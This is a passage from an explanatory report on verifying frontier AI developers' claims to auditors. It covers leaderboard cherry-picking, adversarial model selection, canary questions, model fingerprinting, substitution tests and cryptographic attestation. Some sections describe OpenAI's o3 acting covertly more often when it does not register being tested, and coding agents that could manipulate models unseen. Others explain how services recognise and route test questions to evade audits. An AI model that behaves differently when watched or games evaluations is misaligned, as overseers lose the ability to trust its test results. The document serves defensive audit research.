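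Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a company that can publish only its highest score benefits from noise. LMArena's stronger objection was to the estimated size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' simulations put it at about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It put the real gain at around 11 points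 after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

LMArena is probably right that fresh votes remove the benefit of luck, but a company can still benefit from submitting a variant that voters really prefer. LMArena considers this legitimate because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That seems fair if the company then releases the variant it chose. But Meta released a different variant, which ranked about 30 places lower, and that gap looks too large for luck alone to explain.

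Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, while LMArena relies on cooperation from the companies it ranks. LMArena also said it had only ever published results for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the Maverick score. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply to the paper skipped the question of cherry-picking.

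The rules have since become stricter. Under LMArena's May 2025 policy, if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, its score stayed provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. By April 2026, a company that wanted a listing shortly before release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena (formerly LMArena) will remove the model if the two differ. Companies may still test several variants privately, so the new rules deal better with companies submitting a different model from the one they release than with companies choosing the variant that scores best.

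### Choosing among equally good models

When a company chooses a model for its leaderboard score, the score measures the quality the company is trying to maximise. This kind of selection is harder to notice when the company advertises one property, such as accuracy, but chooses its model for another.

Suppose two models for deciding loans are each wrong about 200 of 1,000 applicants. If they are wrong about different people, they disagree on 400. A bank that wanted to refuse one of those 400 could choose the model that refuses them and truthfully call it one of the best available, because the two models are equally accurate.

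In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied how far a motivated developer could take this. They trained a reference model, the one an honest analyst would have picked, and counted any other model as equally good if its error exceeded the reference model's by no more than a small margin, such as 1%. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome.

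In what Chou and colleagues call hard manipulation, a developer edits the parameters of a finished model to change a chosen answer. In many models, the last step multiplies each person's list of internal values, φ(x), by a list of parameters, adds the products, and converts the total into a probability. To shift only one person's total by Δ, the developer needs a change d to the parameters such that d·φ(x) equals Δ for that person and zero for everyone else. Chou and colleagues proved that such a change exists for every person in the data if and only if nobody's list of values is a weighted sum of other people's lists. Roughly, the model needs at least as many editable parameters as there are people in the data.

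They tested this on four standard datasets about credit, rearrest and income. They could reverse the decision for all but one person in the validation data while keeping the error within 1% of the reference model's.

In soft manipulation, the developer trains many models in ordinary ways, varying the model type, settings and treatment of missing data, then keeps one that gives the desired answer, without editing anything. Chou and colleagues trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset. The table shows the percentage of people for whom at least one equally good model reversed the reference model's decision. The extra checks covered how well the model ranked people, whether its probabilities matched real outcomes, and whether it favoured one group over another.

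| What the model predicts | Error up to 0.1% higher | Up to 1% higher | Up to 1% higher, with extra checks | Up to 5% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity credit | 0% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Rearrest within two years | 25.4% | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Income above $50,000 | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| Good or bad credit risk (German bank) | 41.5% | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

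The extra checks helped but still left much room for manipulation. The results varied widely, and the German figures come from a test set of only 200 people.

Selection can also change a conclusion about a whole population. Chou and colleagues estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. The reference model put it at 32%. Equally good models from the soft search gave estimates from −11% to 48%, where a negative figure would mean that climate change had reduced the risk. With extra checks on accuracy, the range was still 1% to 32%. A company defending a climate lawsuit would benefit from choosing the model with the lowest estimate.

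Comparing the chosen model with a second one doesn't fully solve the problem either. Chou and colleagues tested Reconcile, an algorithm that adjusts two disagreeing models against known outcomes until they mostly agree. It usually resolved the disagreements. But when they deliberately picked a model to reverse a decision about someone, the reversal survived two to seven times as often as when they picked a model at random.

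### What an auditor would need to see

Neither kind of manipulation shows up in black-box testing, according to Chou and colleagues. The model answers consistently, and no single answer reveals that someone intended it. Documentation doesn't help much if the company can truthfully call an edit "post-processing" and a search "model search".

An auditor with access to the training data and code can detect hard manipulation by training the original model and seeing that it differs from the edited one. Rerunning the code doesn't reveal soft manipulation, because the developer did train the chosen model with that code and data, and the rerun reproduces it. To detect soft manipulation, the auditor would need to know about the thousands of models the developer discarded.

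Chou and colleagues therefore recommend pre-registration, in which the developer commits to a search plan before starting. The plan could list the types of model the developer will try, the settings, and the rule for choosing which model to submit. The auditor can then check whether the submitted model is the one the plan should have produced. Regulators of drug trials already require companies to register their statistical analyses beforehand.

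A dishonest developer could still run the search secretly, find the model it wants and then register a plan that leads to it. To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence that no earlier search took place, as well as a reliable date on the plan. That evidence again requires completeness, although the developer now has to hide a whole search and lie about when it happened.

Pre-registration also suits a single analysis better than a product that changes constantly. For such products, Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions, so that a company can't answer a complaint about one model with results from another. A frontier AI developer probably couldn't fix its whole training plan in advance, but it could commit to running specific safety tests on specific checkpoints and reporting all the results.

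Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, on models used in fields such as insurance, hiring and criminal justice. Companies nearly everywhere had to provide some documentation, and auditors or courts could often request more. They found pre-registration only in academic research, where it was voluntary.

The experiments used models that make predictions from tables of data, and Chou and colleagues warn that language models may behave differently, so we can infer little about frontier AI from the percentages. Frontier developers still have the opportunity for selection, because they commonly finish training with several candidates that perform about equally well overall, as Singh and colleagues note. Checking for hard manipulation may also be more difficult, because few auditors could afford to repeat the training of a frontier model.

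### When the model misleads its developer

A company can also give auditors false evidence without knowing it. Chou and colleagues describe how this could happen with AI coding agents. An honest developer might ask an agent to find the best-scoring model, and the agent might try thousands of variants, or even edit the parameters, to do so. The developer would then unknowingly give auditors a manipulated model. Reading the agent's code may not reveal the problem. In studies that Chou and colleagues cite, auditors had only modest success in catching sabotage in machine learning code.

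The audited model can also mislead auditors by behaving differently during a test. In the experiment with OpenAI's o3 described earlier, covert actions became almost twice as common once researchers removed the model's thoughts about being tested. A company could have reported the lower rate in good faith.

To an auditor, this could look just like Volkswagen's deception, with good behaviour in the test and worse behaviour outside it. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the test, while a language model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. Comparing behaviour in tests and real use can reveal the gap. To establish who is responsible for it, the auditor also needs evidence of what staff knew, such as training records, internal messages and the company's response when somebody first noticed.

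A company's honest mistake can become deception if its researchers discover that a model recognises tests and managers still present the test results to auditors without mentioning this. An honest company would tell the auditors and help them investigate, for example by letting them examine the model's internal activity. Auditors who suspect the company itself can't rely on such help, because the company could supply a different model for that examination too.

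## Can an auditor tell whether the answers and the model are the real ones?

Statistical tests on the outputs of a company's systems can detect altered answers or a substituted model if the auditor has something trustworthy to compare the answers with.

Companies have already exploited knowing what an auditor will ask. When Japanese regulators searched Meta's public ad library for scams, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names they used, according to a 2025 Reuters report. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up, without filtering scams more generally. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and proposes a way to stop companies from tailoring their answers.

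### How few answers a company needs to change

Godinot and colleagues study models that answer yes or no, such as one that approves or refuses loans. The auditor tests whether the model treats two groups alike by measuring the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the shares of each group that get a yes. If a model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. The company passes if the gap in the answers it gives the auditor is no larger than a tolerance, ε.

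A company whose true gap d exceeds ε can pass without changing the model by altering some answers before returning them. Each altered answer shifts one group's approval rate by 1/n, where n is the number of questions about that group, so alterations in the smaller group have the most effect. If that group has n_min questions, the company has to alter at least (d − ε) × n_min answers.

A company often needs to change very few answers to hide a gap between two groups that is over the limit. In an audit of 400 questions, half about each group, it can hide an excess of 0.01 by changing two answers. Hiding an excess of 0.05 takes ten changes, or only two if the smaller group accounts for a tenth of the questions.

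### Planting questions with known answers

Auditors can look for such changes with canaries, test questions for which they already know the model's real answers. They can get those answers by asking the same questions through an ordinary customer account. Godinot and colleagues also suggest crowdsourced labels, but those give the correct answer, which the real model may get wrong.

The auditor mixes the canaries in with the other questions and detects the manipulation if the company alters the answer to at least one of them. The probability of this is

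1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where:

- n is the number of questions in the audit.
- m is the number of questions whose answers the company alters.
- k is the number of canaries.
- q is the probability that the company can't distinguish a canary from the other questions.

Each canary has a qm/n chance of exposing the company, so the chance that all k miss is (1 − qm/n)^k. Suppose the company alters 50 of 1,000 answers and can't recognise any canaries, so q = 1. Each canary then has a 5% chance of exposing it. With 20 canaries the auditor detects the manipulation with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and with 60 canaries the probability is 95%. If the company recognises half the canaries and answers those honestly, the probability with 60 canaries falls to 78%.

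Canaries work badly against a company that needs to alter only a few answers. By the same formula, 60 canaries would catch two altered answers among 400 only about 26% of the time. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to know more than 300 of the 400 true answers beforehand, leaving fewer than 100 to learn from the company.

They work much better against wholesale changes. If a developer switches on an extra safety filter for the entire audit, many answers change at once, and the auditor may be able to expose the filter by repeating a handful of questions from an account the developer can't link to the audit. A chatbot's answers vary at random, though, so the auditor has to look for a consistent difference, such as the auditor's account getting refusals where the customer's account gets help.

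### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

To make manipulation harder, Godinot and colleagues hide the audit questions in a larger set. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, so that the auditor would notice any later change.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample and reads only those answers.
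4. The auditor calculates the gap in the sample and compares it with the tolerance.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a method for looking up a database entry without the database's owner learning which one. The auditor encrypts a list that has a one at the position of the entry it wants and zeros everywhere else. The company multiplies its table of answers by this list without decrypting it, which produces an encrypted copy of the wanted answer that only the auditor can read. The method also protects the company, because the auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

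A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing now has to reduce the gap across the whole candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, since a random sample may look worse than the full set. Godinot and colleagues prove that the company passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it brings the gap in the full set down to

ε − √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

where n_min is now the size of the smaller group in the sample. The margin can be very large. With 200 questions about each group and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.21, which exceeds any tolerance below that figure. The company then can't reach the target, and the safest thing it can do is remove the gap completely.

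Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for models trained on three datasets, setting the tolerance at half of each model's true gap. The company wanted an 80% chance of passing, and the auditor had up to 50 canaries, with q apparently set at 0.8. These are four of their seven comparisons:

| Prediction and groups compared | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden sample | Detection with 50 canaries, ordinary audit | Detection with 50 canaries, hidden sample |
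|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Rearrest, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Rearrest, by gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hidden sample roughly doubles the share of altered answers, and detection rises accordingly, because the company has to remove the whole gap to be safe, whereas an ordinary audit requires it to hide only half. A company willing to gamble could reduce the gap in the candidate set just to the tolerance. It would then alter about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit and pass roughly half the time. The proof shows how many changes are enough for a safe pass, but it doesn't show that a company needs that many to have a chance of passing.

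Retrieving one entry takes about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and under four seconds from an eight-gigabyte table. The company doesn't have to change its model, but it has to answer every candidate question. That takes little computation for a loan model but would take a great deal for a frontier model attempting long hacking tasks.

The company still knows the full candidate set and can prepare for all of it. Godinot and colleagues suggest a stronger protocol that runs the model on encrypted questions, so the company never sees them. Running models this way is still too slow and cumbersome for most uses. Until it becomes practical, hiding the sample mainly helps when the company wants to change as few answers as possible.

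### How much more access, data and computing power help

An auditor without a customer account can't compare the company's response with the one a customer would get, and has to judge from that response alone whether it is genuine. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much it helps to have deeper access to the model, more questions, and more computing power for the auditor's analysis.

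Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers, each on its own artificial data. Each classifier took five numbers as input, passed them through three hidden layers (the intermediate steps of its calculation), and answered yes or no. In the simulated deception, the developer received one question but returned the model's response to another. The researchers made the swap hard to spot by choosing a similar question that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

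They then trained detectors, which were also small neural networks, on about 1,050 of the classifiers and tested them on about 240 others. They measured each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Detectors given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of questions. Adding the model's raw numerical score raised this by 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because the first layer retains information about the question that later layers lose. More questions helped up to about 100 per model, but larger detectors rarely helped.

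These gains bring the average score to only about 0.69, so even an auditor with full access would often be wrong about a single response. Clumsier deception was much easier to catch. When Goyal and colleagues swapped in the most similar question with the opposite answer, the raw scores fell so close to the borderline between yes and no that they revealed nearly every swap.

The value of each resource depended heavily on the task. Goyal and colleagues also tested detectors that estimated a classifier's fairness gap, and others that recognised lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters:

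| Task | Deeper access | More questions or transcripts | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting swapped responses | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 questions per model | Rarely helps |
| Estimating the fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger detectors | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting a language model's lies | One hidden layer adds 0.13 to AUROC; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

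Fairness depends only on a model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it well from outside by asking enough questions. For detecting lies, 100 transcripts plus access to one hidden layer scored slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without that access (0.92 against 0.90). But the lie detectors did far worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, with their average score falling from 0.99 to 0.67, so an auditor couldn't assume that they would recognise a new form of deception.

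Goyal and colleagues want auditors and companies to negotiate over all three resources together, so that an auditor could, for example, accept less access in return for more data. Their results suggest that this trade wouldn't work for swapped responses, since no amount of data made up for seeing only the answers. A customer account probably helps a black-box auditor more than a longer list of questions. However, the classifiers were tiny, and a real auditor wouldn't have a thousand similar frontier models with known deceptions to train a detector on.

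### Recognising a model by its habits

In all these cases the developer tampers with the answers of the right model. It could also give the auditor one model and its customers another. Language models choose their words partly at random, but each model's choices follow their own pattern, and auditors can use these patterns to detect a substitution. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a Gemma model asked for a random digit in new conversations answered 3 in 94% of cases.

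These habits form a statistical fingerprint. In an invented example, the audited model answers "7" to 60% of requests for a random digit, and a possible substitute does so 30% of the time. One answer is weak evidence of which model produced it. After 20 requests, an auditor who treats ten or more sevens as a match would wrongly reject the real model about 13% of the time and wrongly accept the substitute about 5% of the time. After 60 requests, with a cut-off of 27 sevens, both error rates fall to about 1%.

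Auditors can also compare two sets of answers without knowing which patterns to look for. They measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets. If one model wrote both, the two figures should be close. Auditors then shuffle the answers between the sets many times to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce. Model Equality Testing, a widely used method, works this way.

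Most of this research is about resellers, which offer many developers' models through one service and can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model. In one study of unofficial resellers, about 46% of the services tested failed a fingerprint check, and one that advertised GPT-5 appeared to run the much smaller GLM-4-9B. An auditor of a frontier developer could use the same tests to compare the model it examined with the one customers get.

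### When only some requests go to the substitute

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces a test called IRIS, in which the auditor asks a service for random numbers and short random strings. The auditor needs only the text of the replies, plus a trusted source of the genuine model for comparison. Samples from likely substitutes help the auditor plan the test and identify which model replaced the genuine one.

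A classifier estimates the probability that the genuine model produced each reply, using 179 statistics about the reply, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs of repeated symbols are. The auditor runs a small pilot on known models to calculate how many questions the test will need, and fixes that number before contacting the suspect service.

If the service replaces every reply, the auditor needs very few questions. Across 17 commercial and open models, AUROC reached 0.99 after eight. It is harder when the service sends only a share of requests to the substitute, because most of the replies are then genuine. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by mixing real replies from pairs of models. The table shows how often 80 questions exposed the mixture, with and without samples of the substitute:

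| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Detected, with samples of the substitute | Detected, without samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 10% | 30% | 32% |
| 20% | 67% | 61% |
| 30% | 85% | 78% |
| 50% | 96% | 91% |

The auditor therefore doesn't have to guess the substitute in advance. When given samples from the substitute, IRIS also estimated the share of replaced requests to within about four percentage points.

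The table leaves out the hardest cases. The main figures cover 218 of 272 pairs of models, because in the other 54 the two models' habits were too similar or the genuine model's habits were too ordinary. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini. This matters for audits because a developer would probably substitute another version of its own model. Over all 272 pairs, the test could reliably detect a 30% share in only about half. The false alarm rate averaged under 2% but reached 56% for one pair. A stricter version of the test lowered that maximum to 39% but missed more substitutions.

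The smaller the share of requests that goes to a substitute model, the more questions an auditor needs to detect it. IRIS counts "tells", replies that would be very unusual for the genuine model. If a share ε of requests goes to the substitute, and a fraction t of the substitute's replies are tells, the auditor needs about ln(1/δ) / (εt) questions to keep the chance of missing the substitution below δ. With t = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is about 20 questions for a 30% share and 600 for a 1% share.

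This calculation assumes that the genuine model almost never produces a tell. To be confident of that, the auditor must first collect many genuine replies. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 5% false alarm rate, 1,000 replies support a test of at most 16 questions, and 10,000 support at most 166. When the two models are harder to tell apart, the number of questions needed grows with 1/ε², so detecting a share half as large takes four times as many. A company that sent one customer in a thousand to a different model would be very hard to catch this way.

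### When a long conversation changes the fingerprint

Fingerprints also depend on what came earlier in a conversation. Tian studied a reseller that answers the first four turns with the genuine model and the next four with a cheaper one. Because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each turn, the last four turns account for 79% of the input, and the reseller saves more than half the cost.

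The substitute picks up the style of the earlier replies, which makes it harder to recognise. A text classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72% when DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet, and from 87% to 54% when the substitute was Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same developer as Sonnet.

Long conversations also change a genuine model's outputs. The random digit Gemma produced most often shifted from 3 to 7. A test calibrated on new conversations wrongly flagged the real Gemma in every long conversation and the real Claude Sonnet in 28% of them. A standard equality test rejected each of the nine genuine models Tian tried in 55% to 100% of repetitions.

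Tian's solution, LINEUP, compares replies to the same conversation. At each turn, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model four times and ranks the suspect reply among the four official ones by how typical it is of that model. If the same model wrote all five, the suspect reply has a one in five chance of ranking last at any one turn, and a one in 625 chance of ranking last at four turns in a row. LINEUP combines the ranks from several turns, so it can detect a substitute model even if the suspect reply doesn't rank last every time.

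The auditor needs access to the official model but no internal information, no samples of the substitute, and no earlier sessions for calibration. Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol with three substitutes each. After four turns, it detected 81% of 240 sessions with a substitute and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 160 honest ones. For Sonnet, the 16 official replies cost about $0.45. A variant that compared the replies in more detail caught every substitute with about the same false-alarm rate.

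This test was also less effective when the service replaced only some of the replies. In experiments with open models, LINEUP detected every full substitution after eight turns, about 79% of cases where the service replaced half the replies, and about 35% where it replaced a quarter.

A false alarm rate of 5.6% is acceptable for one check but awkward for continuous verification. An auditor who ran one session a week would get about three false alarms a year from an honest company. Repeating a failed test before raising the matter would help a lot, since an honest company would fail two independent sessions only about 0.3% of the time.

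### A hidden mark in the reasoning summary

If the company cooperates at the start, the auditor can give each model an artificial fingerprint, which is easier to detect than the model's natural habits. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts this fingerprint in the reasoning summary, a short account of the model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer.

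The auditor first gets trusted access to each model the company offers. A secret key selects about 30% of the vocabulary for each model, with limited overlap between models. The auditor then trains an adapter, a small addition to the model that makes its summaries use the selected words more often. The company runs the adapter whenever the model writes a summary. To check a summary later, the auditor needs only the text, the name of the claimed model and the key.

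An unmarked 200-word summary would contain about 60 of the selected words, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. If the adapter raises the share from 30% to 45%, a summary of that length contains 90, which is more than four standard deviations above the unmarked level.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method, called SUMMARK, mainly on four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, it detected on average 99.9% of substitutions on mathematical questions, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming questions. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. The marks had little effect on answer quality.

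SUMMARY also works better against partial substitution, because the auditor can judge each summary separately. Suppose a company replaces the model for 50 of 1,000 requests. At the rates for general questions, the auditor would flag about 58 summaries, compared with about 10 for an honest company. The auditor would easily notice the excess, but couldn't be sure about any single summary.

The method checks the summary but not the answer, a serious gap that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A company could have the claimed model write the summary and a different one write the answer. The auditor also has to trust the company to run the adapter without copying it, and the paper doesn't work out how to enforce this. Rewriting the summaries in another language and back lowered average detection to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate marked summaries passed the test 63% of the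 time. SUMMARK is therefore better suited to checking a company that agrees to checks and might later cut corners than one that sets out to defeat them.

### Ordinary updates can look like substitution

A mismatch shows that two systems behave differently, but not why. Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare companies that served the same open model, and it flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. The differences had technical causes, such as different software or quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. SUMMARK also flagged most quantized versions of three models, but often missed those of the fourth.

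The official service can also change between the two halves of a test. In an early trial of LINEUP, Tian collected the official replies two to four days after the suspect ones, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions. Collecting both at the same time brought false alarms back to the expected rate.

Auditors can partly choose which differences count. When LINEUP used a classifier that estimates which model wrote a reply, it mostly ignored harmless changes, such as a new system prompt or a different sampling temperature (which controls how random the replies are). When it used a score based on the exact probabilities of the words, it rejected every session in which the temperature had changed. The stricter version suits audit findings that depend on exact settings, but an honest company will fail it more often.

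After finding a mismatch, the auditor asks what changed and checks the answer against the company's records. A quick explanation that matches the release log is reassuring. If the company had promised to report changes and didn't, the mismatch matters even if the cause was harmless, because the audit finding may no longer apply.

### Companies can recognise some tests

Some test questions are easy to recognise because people seldom ask a chatbot for a random digit several times in a row. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of common test questions, including requests for random numbers, while mistaking only 1% of real users' requests for tests. A dishonest service could use such a filter to send test questions to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute, and the auditor would get a perfect match.

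Questions about obscure facts are harder to spot: the same classifier recognised none of them at first, and 40% after it was given an example. LINEUP avoids the problem by auditing ordinary conversation. However, a service that knows how the auditor scores replies can generate several and return the most convincing one. In Tian's experiments, choosing the best of eight replies lowered detection from 90% to 78%, so auditors should keep the scoring method private.

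A developer that recognises the auditor's account doesn't need to filter questions. Auditors therefore need accounts that the developer can't connect to them, with payment details, locations and usage patterns like those of ordinary customers. A contract that requires auditors to identify themselves on every request would defeat most of the tests described here.

### The reference has to be genuine

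Every comparison also depends on having the right model to compare with, even when the auditor has the weights. The test in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) compares a published model with its original version to find out whether someone has removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. It separated 57 models altered this way from 37 harmless modifications with an AUROC of 0.95. But if the person submitting the model chooses an already altered version as the "original", the test can miss the removal.

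An auditor of a frontier developer has the same difficulty. LINEUP takes its references from the developer's official service, which makes sense for checking a reseller. If the developer is the suspect, a match shows only that two services under its control behave alike. The model that the auditor examined on the company's premises is a better reference, because comparing it with the public product tests whether the public is getting the model that was audited, which is what matters to readers of the audit. The auditor still has to know that the company hasn't replaced the reference since the examination, which a statistical test can't establish but a signed copy of the checkpoint could.

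## Can hardware and cryptography show that nothing was left out?

A signed copy of a checkpoint lets an auditor confirm that the company hasn't replaced the model since the examination, but it doesn't show that the company has no other models. The company could give the auditor only genuine files and still leave out its most dangerous system.

The auditor also needs a total that the company didn't supply, such as the number of chips in a building, the electricity they drew or the data that crossed a cable, because authenticating more of the company's files doesn't solve this completeness problem. If the company has to explain every part of that total, a hidden project should leave some of it unaccounted for.

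| Tool | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | Two files are identical | Whether the company uses the file, and what other files exist |
| Commitment | The company chose the file before it knew the test | Whether it chose the right file |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody changed or deleted an entry afterwards | False entries, and events that nobody logged |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation on hidden data gave the stated result | Everything outside that calculation |
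| Proof of training | The model came from the committed data by the stated method | Other training runs |
| Secure enclave with hardware attestation | A genuine chip ran a particular program | Work outside the enclave, and attacks by the chip's owner |
| Device that hashes all traffic in and out of a data centre | The traffic the company shows later is the traffic that crossed the cable | Work whose results stay inside, and other ways out |
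| Compute accounting | Hidden work on known chips was no larger than the unexplained gap | Unknown chips, and any work that fits in the gap |

### Hashes, commitments and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one weight in a model changes the whole string, and finding two different files with the same hash should be practically impossible. A company that publishes the hash of a model has committed to that model without revealing it. For something easy to guess, such as a yes-or-no test result, the company also has to add a secret random number before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash both answers and see which one matched.

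A tamper-evident log extends this to a series of records. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so altering or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. An auditor who kept the latest hash will notice the change. A company could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, unless it has to publish the latest hash where everyone can see it.

Such a log would expose the company in the earlier example, which removed one alarming result from a thousand before handing over the rest. But if staff had run that test on a machine not connected to the log, the log would be incomplete and still pass every check.

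### Following one model from commitment to customer

Suppose a company claims that the model it committed to is the one that was tested and is now served. The auditor needs evidence of the commitment, the test and the deployment, and evidence that all three involved the same model.

The company starts by publishing a hash. If the hash covers only the weights, the company can still change the system prompt, filters or software, so the hash should cover those too. The auditor must also know where the hash came from. Hurtado concludes that a checkpoint audit needs an original with either a hash signed by its publisher or a history recorded by secure hardware.

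For the test, the company could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose the following procedure:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The company commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The company runs the model on them and sends the score, with a proof that the committed model produced it.

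Because the auditor chooses the texts last, the company can't train the model on them first. The auditor never sees the weights.

Liang and colleagues estimated that one data-centre GPU would take 41 to 59 seconds to produce a proof for a 512-token text with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second. These estimates add up separate measurements of the model's operations on artificial data, rather than timing a complete proof. The company must also commit to the weights once per model, which takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half.

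Longer tests are a bigger obstacle. More than half the proving time goes into a step that compares every token with every other, so that step takes about a hundred times as much work for a text ten times as long. The method also measures how well a version of the model with rounded weights predicts a given text. A realistic hacking test, in which the model acts over thousands of steps, is far beyond this method.

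A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, can run ordinary tests. It isolates the program and encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter it. The chip signs a record of the software the enclave runs. This record, called a hardware attestation, depends on a secret key that the chip's maker vouches for.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to connect all three parts of the claim. The company sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and code. Neither sees the other's material, so the company can't tailor its answers to the questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test. Later, a second enclave loads the model for customers and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the record.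 Each customer can get a signed statement linking their question and answer to the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit. It ran on CPUs because the enclaves they used didn't support GPUs. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar CPUs without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave produced fewer than two tokens a second, while the GPU produced about 200. The compressed model scored 51% on a general knowledge test and the full version scored 59%, so an audit of the compressed model is only an approximate guide to the original.

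Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to bring the extra cost down to about five times that of ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has already tested its PySyft software on such enclaves in Nvidia H100 GPUs. The test, run with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, protected both the model and the evaluation, but it covered only small systems that weren't in production.

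A company that doesn't serve customers from an enclave could let a verifier recalculate some of its answers, but the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware. *DiFR* (2025) describes two methods that allow for this. The first compares the company's output with a recalculation that uses the same random choices, and reliably detects a wrong configuration using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. It checks the batch as a whole, so it can't verify each answer individually. The second also compares the model's internal values, and can detect even small changes in numerical precision from a single token.

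Unlike the statistical tests in the previous section, these methods tie an answer to a particular committed model. But the company could pass every check and still run a different model for its own staff, because the claim covers only the committed model.

### Proving how a company trained a model

A proof of training shows which data and method produced a model. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built a system called ZKAudit that does this for small models. The company first commits to every training example. Public random numbers then set the order of the examples, so the company can't choose an order that favours a particular outcome. The company proves that it updated the weights correctly at each training step, and commits to the final weights.

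Auditors can then ask questions about the hidden data, and the company proves that its answers are correct. In one test, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues checked whether a collection of flower pictures contained images similar to a copyright holder's work, at a cost of $108. Because the proof covers all the data that produced the model, the company can't leave any of it out, but this guarantee applies only to that one model.

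The company could still have trained a second model without any proof. It could also have trained thousands of models, each with a valid proof, and submitted the one with the most convenient answers, as in the soft manipulation that Chou and colleagues studied. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add that the system reveals the model's architecture and doesn't detect harmful examples planted in the data.

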